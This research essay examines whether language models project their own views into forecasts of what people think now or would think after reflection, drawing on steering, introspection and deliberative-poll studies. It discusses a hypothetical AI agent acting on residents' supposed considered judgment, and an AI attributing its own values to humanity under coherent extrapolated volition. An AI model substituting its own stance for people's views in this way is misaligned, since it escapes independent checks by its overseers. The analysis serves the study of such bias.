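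The experimenter could check by rebuilding the stance and popularity vectors inside each group's prompt and comparing the angles between them. If the angles predict which estimates move, a direct push is the more likely explanation. It would also help to measure how far the vector moves the model's stance under each persona, because a weaker effect on the stance would itself weaken the effect on the estimate.

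The warning is not conclusive, because Kozlowski and colleagues measured word associations rather than estimates of public opinion, and they told the model to adopt a perspective. To answer a question such as "What percentage of Republicans support this?", the model only has to describe a perspective, which may not rearrange its representations as much.

Probes have a similar problem. The researchers trained probes to recognize morally acceptable actions, using prompts with no persona. The probes still worked well on uncontroversial actions when the prompt gave the model a liberal or conservative persona. But on controversial actions that conservatives tend to favor, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one. An experimenter using a probe to confirm that steering changed the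 model's stance would need to test the probe under each prompt.

Other researchers steer the persona deliberately. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) simulates survey respondents using vectors built from instructions to answer as, for example, a man or a woman. The model is role-playing other people, so this doesn't test whether it projects its own view.

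### When steered models report on another model

Steering can make a model's answer about itself look more specific than it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large models that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into their neural networks in half of the trials. They steered each model towards one of 821 concepts, such as bread or volcanoes, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

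Neither model claimed to detect steering in control trials without it (30 for Qwen3 235B and 50 for Llama 3.1 405B). When the models were steered, how often they claimed to detect it depended heavily on the layer.

| Model | Detection rate, lowest to highest layer average | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

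These rates could mean that the models noticed the steering, or that steering made them more likely to say yes to any question. The usual check is to ask questions whose answer is obviously no. The steered models still said no to most such questions, including whether penguins live at the North Pole. This suggested that steering had not made them more likely to say yes in general.

A closer control gave a different result. Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered models a transcript in which a researcher asked another model the same question, then asked the steered models whether the other model had received an injected thought. The transcript contained no information that could settle this. At many layers, the steered models still said yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves.

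When the researchers steered Qwen at layers 20 to 35 with strengths of 5 to 6, first-person questions still had an advantage, but Qwen also sometimes said yes to other absurd questions in the same format. In 29 percent of trials at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16 percent it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the first-person advantage as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own internal states. They then noticed that the question about another model used a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, with the same transcript, the detection rate in the early layers was also low. In a short prompt about another model called "Chat," the rate was far higher than in the long one, though often still below the first-person rate.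 They are now less confident about direct access, but still conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened, usually without identifying what it was; three quarters of Qwen's specific wrong guesses were "apple."

The same mistake would be easy to make with stances and predictions. "Do you support a four-day week?" is short, while a request for an estimate might describe the survey, the population and the required format. If steering has less effect in long prompts, the estimate will move less than the stance and the slope will be too low. The two prompts should therefore have similar lengths and layouts. Control questions need the same layout, since unrelated yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem here. A good control question would ask what percentage of adults hold a view unrelated to the vector.

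The stance questions also need to cover both sides of an issue. Buchan's steering cut agreement with one side of evenly balanced opinion questions by 92 percent, but it also cut agreement with the other side by 75 percent. If the questions had covered only the first side, the result would have looked like a large change of stance.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried steering Qwen only while it read the prompt, stopping before it answered. The detection rate stayed almost the same, but at layers 50 to 90 the model mentioned the injected concept less often. An experimenter could run the same test on a model's estimates of public opinion. If the estimate moved only when steering continued during the answer, the vector probably pushed directly on the answer's words or numbers. An estimate that moved even when steering stopped before the answer would fit projection better, though the steered prompt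 could also have affected it directly.

Finally, all these rates cover only coherent answers, and strong steering at some layers left few of them. If a steered model gives a usable percentage in only a tenth of its answers, those answers may not be typical of the rest, so experimenters should report how many they discard.

### Steering a model to call itself conscious

The closest study to the missing experiment is *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, by Kim, Street and colleagues (2026). They built a vector from answers in which a model affirms or denies being conscious, and added it at every token in three small Llama and Gemma models. They then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various things have. The last column shows the change in each rating divided by the 4.87-point change in the models' ratings of themselves.

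| What the models rated | Before steering | After steering | Change relative to self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 7.04 | 1.00 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 0.93 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.01 |
| Natural objects and forces | 2.26 | 6.99 | 0.97 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 0.72 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | 0.02 |

This resembles projection, in that the models attribute to other things what they now claim for themselves. Kim and colleagues see signs that the models use things like themselves as a reference point, because steering pushed the models' ratings much further above people's ratings for chatbots and technology than for animals.

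A simpler explanation fits the ratings at least as well. The vector may push all ratings towards about 7, without any link between the models' view of themselves and their view of rivers. After steering, every rating lies between 6.8 and 7.6, including the one for humans, which started at 7. If similarity mattered much, chatbots should have gained more than natural objects, but they gained slightly less. Asking the steered models to rate something unrelated to minds, such as how durable each thing is, would help distinguish the two explanations.

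The ratings are also the models' own judgments of other things, not predictions of what people believe. The same is true of their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. On life after death, the models' average answer moved from −0.73 to 0.53 on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), which brought it closer to the American average of 0.61.

Adding that question would let the study test for projection by comparing the models' predictions with people's real answers. Chatbots would be a better first topic than life after death, where a model that projected its new belief onto the public would probably become more accurate. The 500 Americans whom Kim and colleagues surveyed gave chatbots an average of 2.57 for having a mind, close to the unsteered models' 2.41 and far below the steered models' 6.95. If a steered model estimated that Americans would answer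 5, either it would have projected its own view onto them or the vector would have raised all its ratings. A question about how durable Americans think chatbots are, on the same scale and in the same format, could help to show which.

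## Predicting what people would think after reflection

A city council may want to know what residents think of a four-day week today and also their considered judgment, meaning what they would think once they were informed and had reflected. A model will estimate either one just as readily, but its estimate of their considered judgment is much harder to check.

Surveys can measure the error in a model's estimate of current opinion, but they usually can't measure what people would think after reflection. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a prediction that 75 percent of residents would support a policy after reflection is off by 5 points or 50. We could still change the model's stance and see whether its prediction changes, but we wouldn't know whether the new prediction was more or less accurate.

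Asking a model what people would conclude if they were well informed may also lead it to give its own view, because the question is close in meaning to "What is the correct conclusion?" A model that favors a policy can recall that many people currently oppose it, but when estimating informed opinion, the model can attribute that opposition to ignorance and predict that well-informed people would favor the policy.

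### Naive realism

People make a similar mistake. In the 1990s Lee Ross, who had led the 1977 study of the false consensus effect, coined the psychological term "naive realism" for the belief that one sees the world as it really is. Ross and Andrew Ward wrote that people with this belief expect others who have the same information and reason well to reach the same conclusions, and assume that anyone who still disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

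A poll can correct someone who overestimates how many people agree with them now. But a naive realist may accept a poll's finding that 60 percent of the public disagrees and still expect most of those people to change their minds once they know the facts.

People can have the same information and still disagree. In a study published in 1954, students from Dartmouth and Princeton watched the same film of a football game between their colleges. The Princeton students saw twice as many infractions by the Dartmouth team as the Dartmouth students did.

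A model could make the naive realist's mistake of expecting informed people to agree with it, even without believing that it is objective. Writers on every side of an issue tend to describe the people who agree with them as well informed. A model trained mostly on one side's writing might associate being informed with that side's conclusion, and might also adopt the conclusion itself. The training data would then have caused both the model's stance and its forecast. The model wouldn't be projecting its stance onto others, but the forecast would be just as misleading.

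### When a prediction should follow the model's own judgment

A model can legitimately use some of its own judgment when it predicts what people would think after reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B. Anyone who predicts what a well-informed Fred would ask for has to use their own belief about where the diamond is.

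The same argument applies to opinions. Suppose a model gives probability q to the claim that the reasons favor a four-day week. It expects a share h of people to support the policy after reflection if the reasons do favor it, and a smaller share l if they don't. Its forecast should be

q × h + (1 − q) × l = l + q × (h − l)

With h = 70 percent and l = 40 percent, a model that is 90 percent confident should forecast 67 percent support, and one that is 20 percent confident should forecast 46 percent. The forecast should therefore rise by 0.3 points for each extra point of confidence. If reflection led everyone to the better-supported view, h would be 100 and l would be 0, and the forecast would simply equal the model's confidence. If reflection had no such tendency, h and l would be equal and the model's judgment should have no effect. (Dawes's argument is different, since it treats one's own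 answer as evidence of what other people are like, not of where the reasons lead.)

The reply is that such a forecast provides no independent check on the model's judgment. Suppose an AI agent plans to put city staff on a four-day week, and first asks itself whether residents would endorse the plan after reflection. If misreading the evidence has made q too high, the forecast will be too high as well, so it won't catch the mistake. This mistake is also harder to discover than one about the diamond, which opening box B would expose.

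The forecast may still be accurate, since a model with good judgment could forecast well in this way, but the council couldn't use it to find out whether the model's judgment was good. The council would do better to ask for h and l separately. Both are claims about how people respond to reasons, so they shouldn't change with the model's confidence that the policy is right. The council could then combine them with its own value of q. A model's stance might still raise both figures, but an experimenter could test for that by changing the stance and asking again.

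### Theories of idealized values

Some theories treat considered judgment as the standard for what to do. Ideal-observer theories in moral philosophy hold that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition," which is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes the AI as predicting what these idealized people would want. If the AI attributed its own values to them, it would act on those values in humanity's name.

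The AI's own values could also affect what it counts as better reflection. One predictor might imagine people after a year of studying economics, and another after a year in a monastery. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people's views in the way they would want, but the AI would have to predict what they would want too.

Yudkowsky proposes some safeguards. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated wish to that person as they are now. Someone helping a friend, Fred, shouldn't go beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and should accept his answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could extrapolate further, but should demand much more certainty before pursuing a goal that people can't yet understand than before warning them against something. "Spread" is his term for how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.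 When the wish is too unpredictable and inconsistent, the AI should leave the question open, consult a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

These safeguards work only if the model can identify when reflection could lead people to different conclusions. Projection would make that harder, because a model that predicts people will come to agree with it will leave out other likely conclusions.

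There may also be no single outcome to predict. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. If their concerns still differed that much after reflection, a model that reported one shared judgment would have to supply part of that judgment itself. Ideal-observer theories avoid this problem by describing one observer instead of many people. But an observer who knew everything and favored nobody might be so unlike a city's residents that the observer's approval would reveal little about what the residents want.

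### Two routes from stance to prediction

A model's stance can influence its forecast in two ways. The model may favor the four-day week because of an argument, and predict that the same argument would persuade other people. It can then state the argument so that someone else can check whether it is sound, whether people already know it, and whether it concerns anything they care about. Alternatively, the stance may influence the forecast directly, without any argument for why other people would agree.

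An experimenter could separate the routes by changing the model's stance with and without new arguments, using the same kind of control copy as in the fine-tuning tests. Suppose the experimenter trains one copy of a model only to answer that it supports the policy, and teaches another copy about a study that found no fall in companies' output. Support for the policy rises by 50 points in both copies. The experimenter then asks each copy what two groups would think after reflection. The table shows invented changes in the copies' forecasts, in points.

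| Group | Copy trained on bare answers | Copy that learned of the study |
|---|---|---|
| People worried about lost output | +9 | +20 |
| People who object to the state setting working hours | +9 | +9 |

The study gives the first group a reason to change its mind but is irrelevant to the second group's objection. The 9 points that appear in every cell therefore seem to come from the direct route, with a slope of 9/50, or 0.18. The other 11 points in the top right cell come from the study. If the model used only reasons, every other cell would be zero.

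Training on bare answers might still have raised the forecast by changing how the model assessed the arguments. A model that has learned to support a policy may produce arguments for it more easily, or infer that good arguments exist even if it can't produce them. To check, the experimenter could ask the retrained copy why people would change their minds, then show its reasons to the original model and ask for a new forecast. If that forecast also rises by about 9 points, the stated reasons may account for the change. If it hardly moves, the retrained copy probably relied on something it did not state.

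### Deliberative polls as a partial answer key

A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample of people, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the argument for such polls "fundamentally counterfactual" because they reveal what the public would think if it were better informed. They are therefore the closest thing to survey data on considered judgment.

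*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They gave their opinions in confidential questionnaires and did not have to reach a consensus. A control group of 844 people who did not take part answered nearly the same questions, and their views barely changed.

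The participants' views changed a lot, in both political directions. Republicans became much less supportive of strict immigration policies, and Democrats turned against some expensive social programs. This makes the poll useful for testing projection, because a model that always predicted a shift toward its own politics would be wrong about many of the proposals.

The first three columns of figures below are real percentages. The last two contain invented figures for a left-leaning model that predicts people would move closer to its own views after reflection.

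| Group and proposal | Support before | Support after | Real change | Model's own support | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: undocumented immigrants must go home before applying to return legally | 79 | 40 | −39 | 10 | −20 |
| Republicans: keep protecting people who came illegally as children | 36 | 61 | +25 | 90 | +20 |
| Democrats: $15 federal minimum wage | 82 | 59 | −23 | 80 | +5 |
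| Democrats: a government-funded bond for every newborn | 62 | 21 | −41 | 70 | +5 |

The model's forecasts are wrong by an average of 24.5 points, compared with 32 for always forecasting no change. All of this advantage comes from immigration, where the model's average error is 12 points. On the two economic proposals its error is 37 points, and it would have done better to forecast no change.

A researcher could also adapt the regression from the correlation test to explain the forecast change using the real change and the model's own support. In this example, the coefficient on own support is 0.37. Four rows are far too few for a real test, but Fishkin and colleagues give results for both parties on 26 proposals, which would provide 52 rows. The regression should also include support before the weekend, since a proposal that starts at 82 percent has more room to fall than to rise.

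The same data could show how much a model's forecasts can justifiably depend on its own stance. If participants tended to move toward the views that the model rated as better supported, there would be some reason to expect the same elsewhere, and so to let the model's stance affect its forecasts. Otherwise, the data would not provide that justification.

The researcher should tell the model the level of support before the discussion, so that mistakes about current opinion don't count as mistakes about change. The poll should also be too recent for the model to have read about it, which makes America in One Room a poor choice. A fairer test would collect forecasts before the results of a new poll came out. Small samples would still limit the precision. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* describes a Pennsylvania poll with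 65 proposals but only 175 voters. At that size, a result near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, and results for each party would be less precise.

### Simulated deliberation

A search found no study that scored a model's direct forecast of how a deliberative poll would change opinion. In the two closest studies, researchers had models play the participants.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models the profiles of participants in America in One Room and had them answer questions as those people, before and after reading briefing materials. Five of the questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, were about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether "they just don't know enough." After the briefing, GPT-5.1's personas were 0.50 points more hostile on average, while the real participants had become less hostile.

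Wali and Tayyab also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash moved in the right direction but 6.5 times too far. This figure is probably much too high, because one of the five statements is favorable ("They have good reasons") and the averages count agreement with it as hostility. With that item reversed, the real participants' hostility fell by 0.62 points instead of 0.21, and Gemini's personas moved about twice as far as they did. GPT-5.1 still moved in the wrong direction.

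Another problem with the comparison is that the models only read the briefing, while the participants also talked for a weekend. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Wali and Tayyab count it as a failure that DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed their opinions, but real people who had only read the briefing might not have changed theirs either.

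A more informative control replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. The personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, although these articles gave them no reason to think better of their political opponents. Any test of forecasts therefore needs a version with irrelevant material, to show how much of the predicted change is unrelated to the arguments.

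Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

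| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

With every model, most agents ended up wanting to halt construction, the opposite of the panel's conclusion. Yet all six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when Jang and colleagues asked for it directly, so a model can evidently recall how a deliberation ended and still fail to reproduce that result in role-play. Because the models already had this information, nobody can use this poll to test their direct forecasts.

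The agents' changes of mind had little to do with other agents' reasons. When each agent spoke alone, without seeing what the others said, the final results were within 9 points of the results when agents could see each other's statements. Jang and colleagues also showed agents the same argument against their position under different labels. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93 percent switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous statement, 34 percent when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18 percent when it was labeled as another participant's.

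The agents weren't simply adopting the model's own stance either. Jang and colleagues also held debates on other Korean policy questions, and asked GPT-6-sol to choose a side without a persona. On climate strategy, the model without a persona preferred adapting to floods and heat waves over expanding renewable energy only 1 percent of the time, but in debates that began evenly split, almost all of its agents ended up preferring adaptation. On climate technology, it always favored renewables over recycling when it had no persona, but most of its agents ended up favoring recycling. At least in these two cases, something about the personas affected the agents' final positions more than the model's own stance did. Asking the model to forecast people's views directly might give different results.

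### A weekend as a stand-in for full reflection

A model that forecast deliberative polls perfectly might still fail to predict people's considered judgment in general. A weekend is a short time to deliberate, and ten months after America in One Room, participants' policy views had moved much of the way back to where they started. Participants may have forgotten good arguments or heard new ones, so it isn't obvious whether their views right after the event or ten months later were closer to their considered judgment.

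Participants' conclusions also depend on how the organizers run the event. The organizers choose which facts and arguments go into the briefing, and a different choice might have produced a different result. Participants may also follow one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three deliberative polling events, finds that the support people voice for a proposal in discussion strongly predicts how opinions change. The link is stronger when they give good justifications, which suggests that reasons matter, but some of the change may come from a wish to agree with others.

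Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests another limit. Researchers can use a weekend to test forecasts of what people would accept after a few days of explanation, but not forecasts of what they would think after decades of learning. There is less evidence about people to constrain those longer forecasts, so the model's own stance can influence them more.

Finally, people increasingly reflect with the help of the models themselves. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. But the polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the conversations did not. People who think an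 issue through with a chatbot may therefore reach different conclusions from people who discuss it with their opponents. If a chatbot's own stance influences those conclusions, its prediction that people would come to agree with it could come true just because of that influence.
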